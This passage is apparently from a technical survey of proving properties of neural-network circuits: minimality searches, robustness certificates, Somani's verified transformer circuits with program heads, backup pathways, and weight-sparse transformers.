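As the first section showed, $\{v_1, v_2, v_3\}$ contains the smaller faithful circuit $\{v_1\}$, so it is not subset-minimal. The circuit $\{v_2, v_4\}$ computes $x_1 \oplus (x_1 \oplus x_2) = x_2$ and is subset-minimal, because neither $v_2$ nor $v_4$ is faithful alone, but it is twice the size of $\{v_1\}$.

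Their example of a quasi-minimal circuit is also locally minimal, since removing any one of its five components changes the output. The full network shows the difference better. Removing $v_1$ changes its output, so it is quasi-minimal, but removing $v_6$ does not, so it is not locally minimal.

### Removing components one at a time

The basic search starts with the full network and goes through its components once, from the last layer to the first. For each component, a verifier tries to prove that the circuit would remain faithful without it. If the proof succeeds, the search removes the component and continues with the smaller circuit. One variant repeats the pass until no more components can be removed. The other puts the components in a fixed order and uses binary search to find a point where removing the first $i$ components keeps the circuit faithful but removing the first $i+1$ does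 not.

| Search | Queries for $n$ components | Queries for $n = 34$ | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary search | About $\log_2 n$ | 6 | Quasi-minimal |
| One pass | $n$ | 34 | Reaches a quasi-minimal circuit along the way |
| Repeated passes | At most $n(n+1)/2$ | 595 | Locally minimal |

On the six-component example, one pass from $v_6$ backwards removes only $v_6$, because every further removal breaks the circuit. Repeating the pass removes nothing more, so the search ends with five components, although $v_1$ alone would be enough.

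Adding components to a faithful circuit can make it unfaithful. For example, $\{v_1\}$ is faithful but $\{v_1, v_2\}$ is not. A faithfulness test is monotonic if every circuit that contains a faithful circuit is also faithful. With a monotonic test, one pass is enough to reach a subset-minimal circuit. Suppose the search ended with a circuit $C$ that contained a smaller faithful circuit $C'$. Take any component $c$ that is in $C$ but not in $C'$. When the search tested removing $c$, the remaining circuit still contained $C'$, so it was faithful by monotonicity. The search would then have removed $c$, which contradicts $c$ being in $C$.

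Hadad and colleagues prove that the test is monotonic if it combines the two kinds of robustness,

$$\|f_C(z \mid \overline{C} = \mathcal{H}_{\overline{C}}(z')) - f_G(z)\| \le \delta \quad \text{for all } z \in \mathcal{Z},\ z' \in \mathcal{Z}',$$

and two conditions hold. First, the domain for patching, $\mathcal{Z}'$, must include the input domain $\mathcal{Z}$. Second, the activations must be closed under concatenation, which means that if we take some components' activations from one input in $\mathcal{Z}'$ and the rest from another, some single input in $\mathcal{Z}'$ must produce that combination. When a component joins the circuit, its activation comes from $z$ instead of $z'$. Under these conditions, the verifier had already covered the resulting combination when the component was still outside.

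The second condition is very strict. In the exclusive-or network with two hidden neurons, inputs of 1 and 1 give $h_1 = 2$, and inputs of 0 and 0 give $h_2 = 0$, but no input gives both. Monotonicity fails as a result. Suppose both domains contain all inputs between 0 and 1, and the allowed error is 1. An empty circuit takes both activations from $z'$, so its output lies between 0 and 1, as the network's does, and it passes. If we add $h_1$ to the circuit, then for $z = (1, 1)$ and $z' = (0, 0)$ it outputs $2 - 0 = 2$ while the network outputs 0, so it fails with an error of 2.

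The condition is even harder to meet when components lie in successive layers, because the first layer's activations determine those of the second. No input can produce the first layer's activations for one image together with a different second-layer activation from another image. Such a network therefore meets the condition only if every component after the first layer is constant on $\mathcal{Z}'$. Hadad and colleagues assume the condition and report no check of it for their networks. Their circuits may still be subset-minimal, but the theorem doesn't establish that they are. The robustness guarantees don't depend on the condition, since the verifier checks them directly.

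### Finding the smallest circuit

Even a subset-minimal circuit can be larger than necessary, and trying every possible circuit would take too long. Hadad and colleagues instead look for small blocking sets. A blocking set is a group of components such that every faithful circuit contains at least one of them. If the test is monotonic, we can check whether a group is a blocking set with one query, by removing the group from the full network and testing whether the remaining circuit is still faithful.

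Suppose a network has components $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$, and a circuit is faithful whenever it contains $a$ and at least one of $b$ and $c$. Then $\{a\}$ and $\{b, c\}$ are blocking sets. Every faithful circuit must contain at least one member of each blocking set. Conversely, any circuit that contains a member of every blocking set is faithful, because the components it leaves out cannot form a blocking set. The smallest faithful circuits are therefore the smallest groups with a member from every blocking set, which here are $\{a, b\}$ and $\{a, c\}$. Computer scientists call such a group a minimum hitting set. Finding one is hard in the worst case, but good solvers exist.

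The algorithm tests single components first, then pairs, then larger groups. After each round, it computes a minimum hitting set of the blocking sets found so far and uses the verifier to check whether that set is a faithful circuit. In the example, the first round finds only the blocking set $\{a\}$, so the hitting set is $\{a\}$, which fails. The second round adds the blocking set $\{b, c\}$, and the new hitting set passes.

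Even when a hitting set fails, no faithful circuit can be smaller than it. Its size is therefore a lower bound, which shows how far the greedy search might be from the best possible result. Both this bound and the proof that a circuit is the smallest depend on monotonicity.

### Results on image networks

Hadad and colleagues used α,β-CROWN to test the method on four image networks. In the network for MNIST handwritten digits, the components were 34 neurons, with 13 and 11 in the two hidden layers and 10 in the output layer. In the other three networks, the components were filters, each of which applies the same small set of weights across the whole image. The datasets for these networks were CIFAR-10 (small photographs of ten kinds of object), GTSRB (German traffic signs) and TaxiNet (runway images from which a network estimates a value for steering an aircraft on the ground).

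For each circuit they chose three test images, from a single class where there were classes. One version of the greedy search compared the circuit with the network on those three images only. The other required a proof for the neighbourhoods around them. Both set everything outside the circuit to zero. The verifier then checked the circuits from the first version on the same neighbourhoods:

| Dataset | Components | Pixel change $\epsilon$ | Size, sampled | Robust, sampled | Size, proved | Time, sampled | Time, proved |
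|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 34 | 0.01 | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 0.31 s | 612 s |
| CIFAR-10 | 72 | 0.015 | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 0.23 s | 2,971 s |
| GTSRB | 48 | 0.001 | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 0.11 s | 991 s |
| TaxiNet | 8 | 0.005 | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 0.01 s | 180 s |

All the proved circuits were robust because the search never removes a component without a proof. More interestingly, robustness required few extra components. On MNIST, the proved circuits contained about four neurons that the sampled circuits lacked, and left out about one that the sampled circuits had.

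The comparison favours the proofs, however, because the sampled version tested three points and did not search for bad inputs between them. A search that also ran adversarial attacks on each candidate circuit might have done much better with a fraction of the computation, although it could not have given a guarantee.

The tolerance is also quite loose. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, the correct class's logit could differ by up to 2, and the other logits were unrestricted, so a certified circuit could give an image a different label from the network. Hadad and colleagues also tried a test on MNIST that was stricter about the label, requiring the correct digit to keep at least half of its original lead over the runner-up. The sampled circuits averaged 5.2 neurons and 73% of them were robust, while the proved circuits averaged 12.0 neurons.

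For patching robustness, they compared proved circuits with circuits found by setting the outside activations to zero or to their averages:

| Dataset | Size, zero | Robust, zero | Size, average | Robust, average | Size, proved | Time, proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 20.0 | 58.0% | 19.2 | 55.7% | 17.0 | 715 s |
| CIFAR-10 | 65.1 | 46.4% | 64.1 | 33.3% | 65.6 | 5,409 s |
| GTSRB | 32.6 | 38.0% | 33.4 | 40.5% | 34.3 | 2,907 s |
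| TaxiNet | 5.8 | 57.1% | 5.4 | 63.3% | 5.4 | 176 s |

Again, all the proved circuits were robust. The percentages for the other circuits exclude cases in which the verifier ran out of time, which happened in 31% of cases on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 circuits also kept about 65 of the 72 filters, so they hardly simplify the network.

On MNIST the proved circuits were smaller than the others, even though their guarantee is stronger. This can happen because components outside the circuit keep nearly correct activations when the neighbourhood is small, as in the example with $h_2$. When Hadad and colleagues halved $\epsilon$ to 0.005, the proved circuits shrank to 11.3 neurons, and when they raised it to 0.05, the circuits grew to 23.2. In one run of a later experiment, the search removed every component because the empty circuit passed the test.

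That later experiment required both kinds of robustness and compared the search methods on 50 single digits. Binary search was the fastest but left the largest circuits, while one greedy pass took longer and found smaller ones. The blocking-set method was the slowest, taking thousands of queries per image to test groups of up to three components. Some greedy circuits were as small as the lower bound from the blocking-set method, so they are the smallest possible if the test is monotonic on this network.

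### How much the proofs cover

Each proof applies only to the neighbourhoods of three images, so three other images of the same digit may lead to a different circuit. A set of 100 such circuits doesn't describe how the network recognises a 7.

The network can be simplified less when the neighbourhood is larger. With $\epsilon = 0.05$ on MNIST, the input-robust circuits grew to an average of 28.8 of the 34 neurons. On TaxiNet, doubling $\epsilon$ to 0.01 left an average of 7.9 of the eight filters. The work on activation patterns showed that even a change of 0.05 per pixel is too small to turn one person's handwritten digit into another person's version of the same digit.

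Part of this growth may be due to the verifier, because each query had a limit of 45 seconds and a component stays in the circuit if the proof isn't finished in time. The networks are also tiny by current standards, with only 10,479 parameters in the MNIST network. Finding a patching-robust circuit for the CIFAR-10 network took about an hour and a half on a large graphics card.

A certificate also does not show what the circuit's components do. Hadad and colleagues examined this informally for a photograph of a bird. The proved circuit contained one first-layer filter that the sampled circuit lacked. On an altered version of the photograph, this filter responded positively to the area below the bird, where most of the alteration was, while the three filters in both circuits did not. They suggest that the extra filter may help stabilise the output. This is a reasonable guess, but it concerns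 one filter and one image and was made without the verifier.

A certificate also does not show which mechanism the network uses. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) points out that Hadad and colleagues' method certifies what a circuit does without establishing that it is the only correct one. In the six-component example, both $\{v_1\}$ and $\{v_2, v_4\}$ always return $x_2$ and neither has a redundant part, but they compute $x_2$ in different ways.

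The choice of patching can even favour the wrong circuit. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, made pairs of equally large circuits by swapping components in and out of circuits known from earlier work. They scored each circuit by how closely its output probabilities matched the model's, then tested it on new prompts, always patching with activations from other prompts. For most tasks, they ranked the circuits in this test by how often they gave the model's answer. For a task about completing a range of years, they ranked them by how often they gave an end year later than the start year.

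On the task about years, the worse circuit scored higher in 4.4% of pairs when scoring used the same kind of patching, and in 53.4% when it patched with zeros. The paper's explanation is that patching changes the inputs of the remaining components, so a circuit can score well because it is robust to the replacements. A proof of input robustness with zeros has the same weakness, since it guarantees agreement under a condition that may never arise in the full network. Patching robustness uses activations that do arise, but in these experiments they came only from images almost identical to the original.

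### Other guarantees for circuits

Several groups published guarantees for larger models in 2026, but each proves something different from Hadad and colleagues' definitions.

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, address the fact that a few changes to the example inputs can lead to a different circuit. Their method deletes a random part of the examples, runs an ordinary circuit search on the rest, and repeats this 1,000 times. It keeps the components that appear in nearly every run and drops the unstable ones. If each example has a deletion probability $p$ and a component must appear with probability above $\tau$, its place in the circuit is safe against any

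$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\ln(1.5 - \tau)}{\ln p} \right\rfloor$$

additions, deletions or substitutions in the example set, with 99.9% confidence. For their image experiments, $p = 0.6$ and $\tau = 0.95$, which gives $r = 1$.

The method works on GPT-2 and on large image classifiers because it doesn't need to analyse the network's arithmetic. It doesn't prove that the circuit reproduces the network's behaviour, though, and the results suggest that the circuit often doesn't. On a set of difficult photographs, the full ResNet-101 was right 7% of the time and the certified circuits 94%. Anani and colleagues take this as a sign that the circuits capture the concept better. But they tested each circuit only on images of its own class, so a crocodile circuit that labelled every image "crocodile" would score 100%.

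Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, certify what attention heads attend to when the vectors of the input tokens change slightly. An earlier analysis of GPT-2 had identified two heads in the first layer that attend to a previous occurrence of the same name. Zhang and colleagues tested both heads on 60 prompts with a repeated name, and could prove that the main target stayed the same on all 60 for one head but on only one for the other. The changes were far too small to turn any token into another, so the second head's behaviour seems fragile even for a single sentence. For deeper layers, their bounds are not fully proven, because they include an error term that was estimated from samples and multiplied by a safety factor.

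Ladner and Althoff joined two networks much as Hadad and colleagues did, but compared a layer of a language model with the sparse autoencoder or transcoder that researchers use to interpret it. For an early layer of GPT-2, they proved that the autoencoder's output typically stays within 1 of the true value in every coordinate when synonyms replace words in a sentence, but the synonyms themselves can change the model's activations by about as much. The proven bound grew in later layers, and so did the errors they found by attacking the autoencoder, so the increase was not just due to looser verification.

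Statistical guarantees take much less computation than proofs if an average is enough. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) treats a circuit's score as the average over a stated population of inputs and patches, and calculates how far the measured average could be from the true one. With Hoeffding's inequality, a margin of one percentage point at 95% confidence takes about 18,400 runs. In experiments on MNIST and GPT-2, the paper's tighter bounds needed 10 to 30 times fewer. These bounds remain valid if a researcher watches the results and stops early, or tests suspected failures more often and reweights the scores to compensate. Like the sample-based guarantees for neuron labels, however, they don't rule out rare failures.

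## Checking transformer circuits against a written program

Hadad and colleagues compare a circuit with the network it came from, so a certified circuit can reproduce the network's mistakes. Another option is to write the intended behaviour as a short program and prove that the circuit follows it. In *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (major revision July 2026), independent researcher Neel Somani does this for two simple tasks. In quote closing, a model reads text with an open quotation mark and chooses between a single and a double closing quote. In bracket type, it chooses between a square and a curly closing bracket. For both tasks, the reference program only has to find the unmatched opening symbol and return the matching closing one.

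### Four properties

Let $T$ be the set of candidate tokens, here the two closing quotes. The decision of a model or circuit $F$ on a prompt $x$ is the candidate with the highest logit:

$$d_T(F, x) = \arg\max_{t \in T} F_t(x).$$

This ignores the rest of the vocabulary, so a circuit that ranks the word "the" above both quotes still counts as correct if it ranks the right quote above the wrong one.

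Let $D$ be a finite list of prompts and $P$ the reference program. Let $C_E$ be the circuit that keeps a set $E$ of connections between components, called edges, and sets the contribution of every other edge to zero. Keeping only the edges in $E$ is stricter than the common practice of keeping all outgoing edges of every component in the circuit. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* found that the common practice can raise a circuit's measured accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

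Somani defines four properties:

- Equivalence: the circuit agrees with the program on every prompt,
$$\forall x \in D:\ d_T(C_E, x) = P(x).$$
- Invariance: prompts that differ only in irrelevant ways, as specified by a relation $R$, get the same decision,
$$d_T(C_E, x_1) = d_T(C_E, x_2) \quad \text{whenever } x_1, x_2 \in D \text{ and } R(x_1, x_2) \text{ holds}.$$
- Edge necessity: removing any single edge changes the decision on at least one prompt,
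$$\forall e \in E\ \exists x \in D:\ d_T(C_E, x) \ne d_T(C_{E \setminus \{e\}}, x).$$
- Robustness: small changes to the final internal state leave the decision alone,
$$G_T(r_E(x) + \eta) = G_T(r_E(x)) \quad \text{for every } x \in D \text{ and every } \eta \text{ with } \|\eta\|_\infty \le \epsilon.$$

In the last formula, $r_E(x)$ is the circuit's residual-stream vector after the last layer, $G_T$ turns that vector into a decision, and $\|\eta\|_\infty \le \epsilon$ means that no coordinate changes by more than $\epsilon$.

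The properties overlap, since equivalence implies invariance if the program gives related prompts the same answer. Edge necessity corresponds to local minimality in the previous section, so removing several edges together might still leave a working circuit. None of the four properties compares the circuit with the full model $M$, so that comparison requires a separate check that $d_T(C_E, x) = d_T(M, x)$.

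### How far the final state can move

If the model has no normalization at the end, its last step is linear. Each token $t$ has an output vector $u_t$ and a constant $b_t$, and its logit is $u_t \cdot r + b_t$, where $r$ is the final residual vector. When the circuit prefers $y$ to $t$, its margin is

$$m = (u_y - u_t)\cdot r + b_y - b_t.$$

Adding $\eta$ to $r$ changes the margin by $(u_y - u_t)\cdot\eta$. Each coordinate of $\eta$ can lower the margin by at most $\epsilon$ times the absolute difference between the two output vectors in that coordinate. By choosing the sign of each coordinate, an adversary can achieve all these reductions at once. The lowest possible margin is therefore $m - \epsilon\|u_y - u_t\|_1$, where $\|\cdot\|_1$ adds up the absolute values of all coordinates. The decision is safe exactly when $\epsilon$ is below the certified radius

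$$\rho = \frac{m}{\|u_y - u_t\|_1}.$$

With more than two candidates, the radius is the smallest of these ratios over all competitors.

For example, suppose the residual vector has three coordinates, $r = (0.5, 0.1, 0.2)$, the constants are zero, and the output vectors are $(1, -0.5, 2)$ for the single quote and $(0, 0.5, 0.5)$ for the double quote. The logits are 0.85 and 0.15, so the margin is 0.7. The output vectors differ by $(1, -1, 1.5)$, which has an L1 length of 3.5, so the radius is $0.7/3.5 = 0.2$. Changing each coordinate by 0.2 in the worst direction turns $r$ into $(0.3, 0.3, 0)$, where both logits are 0.15. If every coordinate changes by less than 0.2, the single quote stays ahead.

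This kind of robustness concerns only the last step of the computation. Replacing a word in the prompt changes the activations in every layer, and the radius does not measure how much of that change reaches the final state.

### A model with 8,000 parameters

Somani first trained a transformer with about 8,000 parameters and a vocabulary of 32 tokens on both tasks. Standard attention and normalization are difficult for solvers, so this model used replacements made of linear pieces. Sparsemax replaced softmax. For two tokens with scores $s_1$ and $s_2$, it gives the first a share of attention equal to $(1 + s_1 - s_2)/2$, limited to the range from 0 to 1. Scores of 0.6 and 0.2 give shares of 0.7 and 0.3, while scores of 2 and 0.5 give shares of exactly 1 and 0. The MLP neurons used LeakyReLU, which multiplies negative inputs by a small constant instead of setting them to zero. BandNorm replaced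 standard normalization.

Each task had 128 possible inputs. The quote circuit had three edges and the bracket circuit had six. Both passed all four checks, with $\epsilon = 0.01$ for robustness.

However, when Somani retrained the same design, the verifier returned "unknown" for robustness on both tasks. To prove robustness with BandNorm, the verifier must first show that no allowed change moves the computation from one linear piece to another. This failed for 64 of the 128 inputs in each task, even with $\epsilon = 0.001$, although Somani found no change that flipped a decision. A version of the model without normalization avoided this problem because the radius formula applies directly, and it passed at every tested value of $\epsilon$ up to 0.01.

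The next step replaced attention heads with small programs. A program head computes its attention shares from the identities and positions of the tokens, for example by attending to the latest quotation mark. Learned matrices still determine what the head copies and where it writes the copy. For a given prompt, the shares are constants, so the solver no longer has to handle products of unknown activations in the scores or the copying step. The number of logical conditions per edge was about 113,000 with BandNorm, 66,000 without normalization, and 31,000 with program heads, although the last figure comes from a circuit with different edges.

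Installing a program does not make the model depend on it. After some ordinary training, the model's outputs were almost the same as before, but it could still do the task with the program heads removed. When Somani penalised this for each head separately, another head took over. The programs became necessary only after Somani had also replaced that head and used training that suppressed the heads both one at a time and together. The resulting circuits passed all four checks.

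A similar doubt applies to larger experiments that replace attention heads with programs, because a replacement can succeed when the head was doing very little. In *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026) had a language model write Python programs that imitate attention heads. They scored each program by how much its attention pattern overlapped with the head's, using a version of intersection over union. The best programs overlapped by 69% on average in GPT-2 and 79% in a Llama model with 3 billion parameters. Replacing a quarter of the heads with programs raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by as little as 16%. But in another model, TinyLlama, deleting the best-matched heads did no more harm than replacing them, up to about a quarter of all heads.

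These results are averages, while Somani accepts a program only if the decision is right on every prompt in the domain. Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2024) take an intermediate position in *Mechanistically Interpreting a Transformer-based 2-SAT Solver*. They give axioms a program must satisfy to count as an interpretation of a network, but require agreement only with high probability and check it on samples.

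### Searching for exact circuits at GPT-2 scale

For a larger test, Somani trained a model the size of GPT-2-small, with 144 attention heads, using sparsemax and LeakyReLU. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) had shown in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* how to remove normalization from trained GPT-2 models. One normalization step at a time, they replaced the divisor, which normally depends on the token's vector, with a fixed average, then trained the model briefly to let it adjust. The remaining operations are linear and can be merged into the neighbouring weights.

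Removing all 25 normalization steps from Somani's model raised its prediction loss by only 0.0087, from 3.1969 to 3.2056. The resulting loss was 0.0716 higher than that of an ordinary GPT-2 that Somani trained for reference, mostly because of sparsemax. Average losses can hide rare problems, though. When Baroni and colleagues removed normalization from the largest GPT-2, its average loss on one dataset rose from 2.4 to 130 because it was extremely overconfident on a few sequences. On the same dataset without tokens that never occurred in the training text, the loss rose by only 0.03.

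Somani then searched the model for small circuits that were always right. In a pilot study, both circuits seemed exact, but the 128 prompts turned out to be 16 templates repeated eight times. In each of the three stricter rounds that followed, Somani chose circuits using one set of prompts, tested them once on fresh prompts, and then added those to the set for choosing the next circuits.

| Round | Prompts for choosing circuits | Fresh prompts | Quote circuit correct | Bracket circuit correct |
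|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 256 | 256 | 256 | 247 |
| B | 512 | 256 | 256 | 255 |
| C | 768 | 512 | 511 | 512 |

In round A, the bracket circuit was right on all the prompts used to choose it. In round C, the quote circuit had 17 edges and missed one prompt. The bracket circuit finally got every fresh prompt right, but it had 340 edges and included all 144 attention heads, so it barely narrowed down where the model does the task.

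Even a perfect score on fresh prompts is weak evidence that a circuit is exact. A circuit that fails on 1% of prompts has about an 8% chance of getting all of 256 random prompts right.

Quote closing and bracket type require the same algorithm with different symbols, so Somani attributes the difference in circuit size to how the model distributes the two behaviours among its components. The search method could also be responsible, because a circuit's size and shape can depend partly on the search that found it. In round C, the search selected circuits first by largest worst-case margin and only then by number of edges, and nobody has ruled out a smaller exact bracket circuit. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* extracted 75 circuits for a copying task from five language models and found that different sets of edges often did the same computation. In all but the smallest model, the edges common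 to most of the circuits kept at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

### The model's other route

Somani's search had selected two attention heads for quote closing, head 11 in layer 7 and head 0 in layer 9. Two runs of 10,000 steps replaced these heads with programs and retrained the whole model, but neither reached perfect agreement. A further run succeeded, though the model still made the same decisions with both program heads removed.

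To find out whether training had created this bypass, Somani removed components from the model as it was before any program was installed. The test used 1,280 prompts, half for each type of quote, so always giving the same answer would get 640 right. The model still got 1,256 right with both heads removed, but only 710 with the whole selected circuit removed.

The alternative route therefore already existed, and it answered 98.1% of the prompts correctly. When Somani installed the two programs without further training, the full model made 23 errors, all among the 24 prompts that the alternative route got wrong. Retraining only had to fix those few prompts, and it could do so without making the model rely on the programs.

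Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured similar redundancy in GPT-2-small in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, using sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", which should continue with "Mary". Three heads normally help to produce the right name, whose logit is 2.57 higher than that of the wrong name. Removing all three heads changes this margin by only 0.28, because eight backup heads compensate. Removing the backups as well does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the effects of removing each head alone.

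Methods that examine only the intact model can miss a backup. Suppose one component outputs 1 only when the main component is missing, and another always outputs 0. Both output 0 in the intact model, and removing either has no effect. Gong and colleagues therefore measured the effect of removing each head both with the main heads present and with them absent, and ranked the heads by how much the effect grew. The probability that a real backup ranked above another head was 0.94, compared with 0.67 for the best method that used only the intact model. Someone must specify the main heads first, and the method ranks likely backups without proving that it has found them all.

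### Building a circuit instead of finding one

Somani responded to the bypass by restricting what training could change. The final method freezes every weight outside the two program heads and trains only parameters whose effect disappears when those heads are removed. The model without the heads is therefore exactly the same before and after training, so training cannot create a new bypass, though it cannot remove the old one either.

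Training only two numbers, one multiplier for each head's output, was enough for both the full model and the circuit alone to get all 1,280 prompts right. Somani kept a version in which the heads' copying matrices were trained too, because it predicted ordinary text slightly better than the two-number version. Its perplexity was 25.57, up from 24.67 before the programs were installed.

The head in layer 9 turned out to be unnecessary. Somani had planned in advance to require that each program head be individually necessary, but dropped this requirement and openly reported the change. A new search removed that head and left a circuit with three edges:

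$$\text{embedding} \to \text{first MLP block} \to \text{program head in layer 7} \to \text{logits}.$$

The embedding is each token's initial vector. The arrangement resembles the string-closing circuit in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), which studies models trained with few connections.

To verify this circuit, Somani processed one prompt at a time:

1. Run the attention program on the prompt, which gives fixed attention shares.
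2. Calculate the input to each LeakyReLU neuron in exact fractions. Its sign determines which linear piece applies.
3. Combine the remaining linear steps to get exact logits for the two quotes, and compare the decision with the reference program's.
4. Repeat the calculation with each edge removed, and compute the certified radius from the margin.

The whole verification took 66.61 seconds. An earlier method, which gave the solver the entire circuit as one large set of conditions, took about 494 seconds just to prepare a single prompt. At that rate, preparing 1,280 prompts would take more than a week.

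The circuit passed all four checks on all 1,280 prompts. Its smallest certified radius was 0.01515, above the required 0.01, and the median was 0.0226. An allowed change of 0.01 is small compared with the fixed standard deviations that replaced normalization, which were about 0.3 near the model's output.

Removing any edge changed the decision on 640 prompts, which is every prompt for one type of quote. This result is less informative than it sounds because the circuit is a chain, and cutting any edge stops information about the opening quote from reaching the output. If the circuit then gives the same answer to every prompt, it must be wrong on half of them.

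### What the proof says about the original model

A proof about a circuit found in a model applies to that part of the model. If the circuit also agrees with the full model on the domain, the proof establishes how the full model's output depends on its input there. Somani's GPT-2-scale proof is about a circuit built into a modified model, so it doesn't show that the original attention heads followed the program or that the original model had a circuit with three edges.

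This matters less if people use the modified model instead of the original, because the proof is then about the mechanism in the model they run. Somani measured only how well the modified model predicts text, so the effect of switching on other abilities is unknown.

The bypass still limits the usefulness of such a proof. If a similar circuit controlled a dangerous behaviour and the model had an equally good alternative route, the behaviour would continue in about 98% of cases after the circuit was disabled. All four properties would still hold, because they describe the circuit with the rest of the model switched off.

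Somani argues in the essay *The Endgame for Mechanistic Interpretability* that "if a bypass exists, formal search will find a concrete counterexample". That requires a query about the full model, such as whether it can still close quotes correctly while the program head is inactive. For the GPT-2-scale model, removing components and running the prompts revealed the bypass without using the verifier. Encoding the rest of the model for a solver would bring back the products of activations that the program head was meant to avoid.

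The idea of building a mechanism from a description goes back at least to McCulloch and Pitts, who assembled nets from formulas. *Tracr* (2023) is a compiler that turns programs into transformer weights, so every part of the model has a known purpose. The compiled models differ from trained ones because each variable has a separate part of the residual stream, and the paper predicts that nobody will ever compile a full language model this way.

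Vergara-Browne and Soto (2025) tried to combine the two approaches in *Tracr-Injection* by training GPT-2-large to imitate the internal states of compiled programs. On a task about balanced parentheses, the trained model was 99.9% accurate on ordinary test examples and 98.5% accurate on examples three times as long. On addition, accuracy fell from 95.0% to 0.9% when the numbers had four digits. A model can therefore learn to imitate a program on familiar inputs without following it elsewhere. A program head avoids part of this problem because the model runs the attention program instead of imitating it. But the matrices that copy information from the selected tokens are learned, and the proof covers them only on the 1,280 prompts. Somani reports that the solver found a counterexample for a very short input outside the domain.

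### What a solver adds to a list of 1,280 prompts

Anyone could check equivalence by running the circuit on all 1,280 prompts and comparing its decisions with the program's, and Somani agrees that this is enough. Checking invariance only requires comparing the same decisions, and checking edge necessity requires at most another 3,840 runs, one for each combination of edge and prompt.

Robustness is different because it covers infinitely many changes to the final state, but the radius formula still decides it with one division per prompt. The solver's search took no measurable time in the final verification.

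The remaining benefit is exact arithmetic, since rounding could make an ordinary run get a near-tie wrong. But the proof covers the exact version of the circuit, not the rounded one people would run, which is the gap Szász and colleagues described. In Somani's checks, the two versions' logits differed by at most about 0.00000001.

A solver would be much more valuable for domains that are too large to list. GPT-2 has roughly 50,000 tokens, so there are about $10^{94}$ possible 20-token prompts. Somani's fast method cannot cover them all because it starts by fixing the prompt. *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs (Technical Report)* (2026) applies model checkers, which use logic solvers to verify programs, to programs written in C-RASP, a small language of transformer-like operations. Model checkers can use induction to cover inputs of every length. Such a proof would cover only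 the program, so applying it to a network would require showing that the two agree on all those inputs.

### Checking a program against a stand-in

Somani also describes a method that leaves the model unchanged. If a circuit $C$ is too hard to encode, one can train a small ReLU network $S$ to imitate its decisions, and then use a solver to compare a proposed program $P$ with $S$. The argument has two links:

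$$d_T(S, x) = d_T(C, x) \quad\text{and}\quad P(x) = d_T(S, x) \quad \text{for all } x \in D.$$

If both hold, the program describes the circuit's decisions on $D$. The weak point is the agreement between the circuit and its stand-in. If the domain is small enough to check this agreement on every input, one could compare the program with the circuit directly, and the proof doesn't need the stand-in. If the domain is larger, the solver's proof applies to the stand-in, whose agreement with the circuit is only estimated.

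Somani tried the method on quote and bracket circuits from weight-sparse models. Each proposed program agreed with all the examples used to choose it. The solver proved that the bracket program matched the stand-in on the whole domain, but it found a counterexample to the quote program. Given an exclamation mark, a double quote and another exclamation mark, the program chose a double quote, while the circuit and its stand-in chose a single quote.

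The program seems to close the quotation correctly, so the circuit may have made a mistake on this counterexample. The program still describes the circuit's behavior incorrectly. The search covered only a restricted set of program templates, so a different program might describe the circuit correctly, including its apparent mistake.

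## Training networks whose parts are easier to verify

Somani had to rebuild part of a trained model before a solver could verify it. Another option is to train networks whose parts are simple from the start. Researchers have tried limiting the number of weights, the number of neurons that can be active at once, and the functions a single neuron can compute.

### Transformers with few connections

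In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained transformers similar to GPT-2 on Python code, keeping only the largest weights in each matrix after every training step and setting the rest to zero. They gradually reduced the number of weights they kept over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. A neuron in these models may have only a handful of inputs, compared with about 2,000 in an ordinary model of the same width.

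They then looked for circuits for 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways to continue a piece of code. Every node (a neuron, or a single number that a layer reads or writes) got an on/off switch, and gradient descent adjusted the switches to keep the task loss low with as few nodes as possible. A node that was off stayed at its average activation over the training text. The target loss was 0.15, or a typical probability of about 86% for the right token.

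The circuit for closing a string has 12 nodes and 9 edges, and works as follows:

1. In the first MLP block, neuron 985 is positive on both kinds of opening quote, so it detects that a string has started.
2. Neuron 460 in the same block is positive on a double quote and negative on a single quote.
3. At the end of the string, an attention head uses the output of neuron 985 to find the opening quote, and copies the output of neuron 460 from there.
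4. The sign of the copied number determines which closing quote the model predicts.

This is simple enough to show what a proof would involve. Suppose the opening quote is a double quote with an attention score of 4 and a copied value of 1. Suppose also that each of the $n$ other tokens has a score of at most 0 and a value between −0.05 and 0.05. The head's output is then at least

$$\frac{e^4 - 0.05n}{e^4 + n},$$

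which is positive for up to 1,091 other tokens. The models read at most 256 tokens, so the sign would always be right. I made up these limits, however, and a solver would have to prove real ones for every text in the domain.

Gao and colleagues tested the circuit by ablation instead. Setting everything outside the circuit to average values preserved the model's performance on the task, and removing the circuit from the full model severely reduced that performance. Across the tasks, circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary (dense) model with a similar loss on general text.

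A readable circuit can also show where a model fails. To decide whether a list is nested, one model averages a signal for open brackets over all the tokens so far and compares the result with a threshold. If each open bracket contributes 1, a nested list with two open brackets averages 2/10 after ten tokens but only 2/40 after 40, below the 1/10 of a short flat list. Gao and colleagues predicted that the model would misclassify long nested lists as flat, and it did. The same attack worked on dense models of similar ability.

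### Small circuits that misdescribe the model

A replication, *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, confirmed that sparse models usually have smaller circuits, but found that the search can produce circuits the model doesn't use. One nonsensical test task was to predict "is" after a male name and "when" after a female name. The search still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was over 95% accurate. A sensible version of the task, with "he" and "she", needed about 10 nodes.

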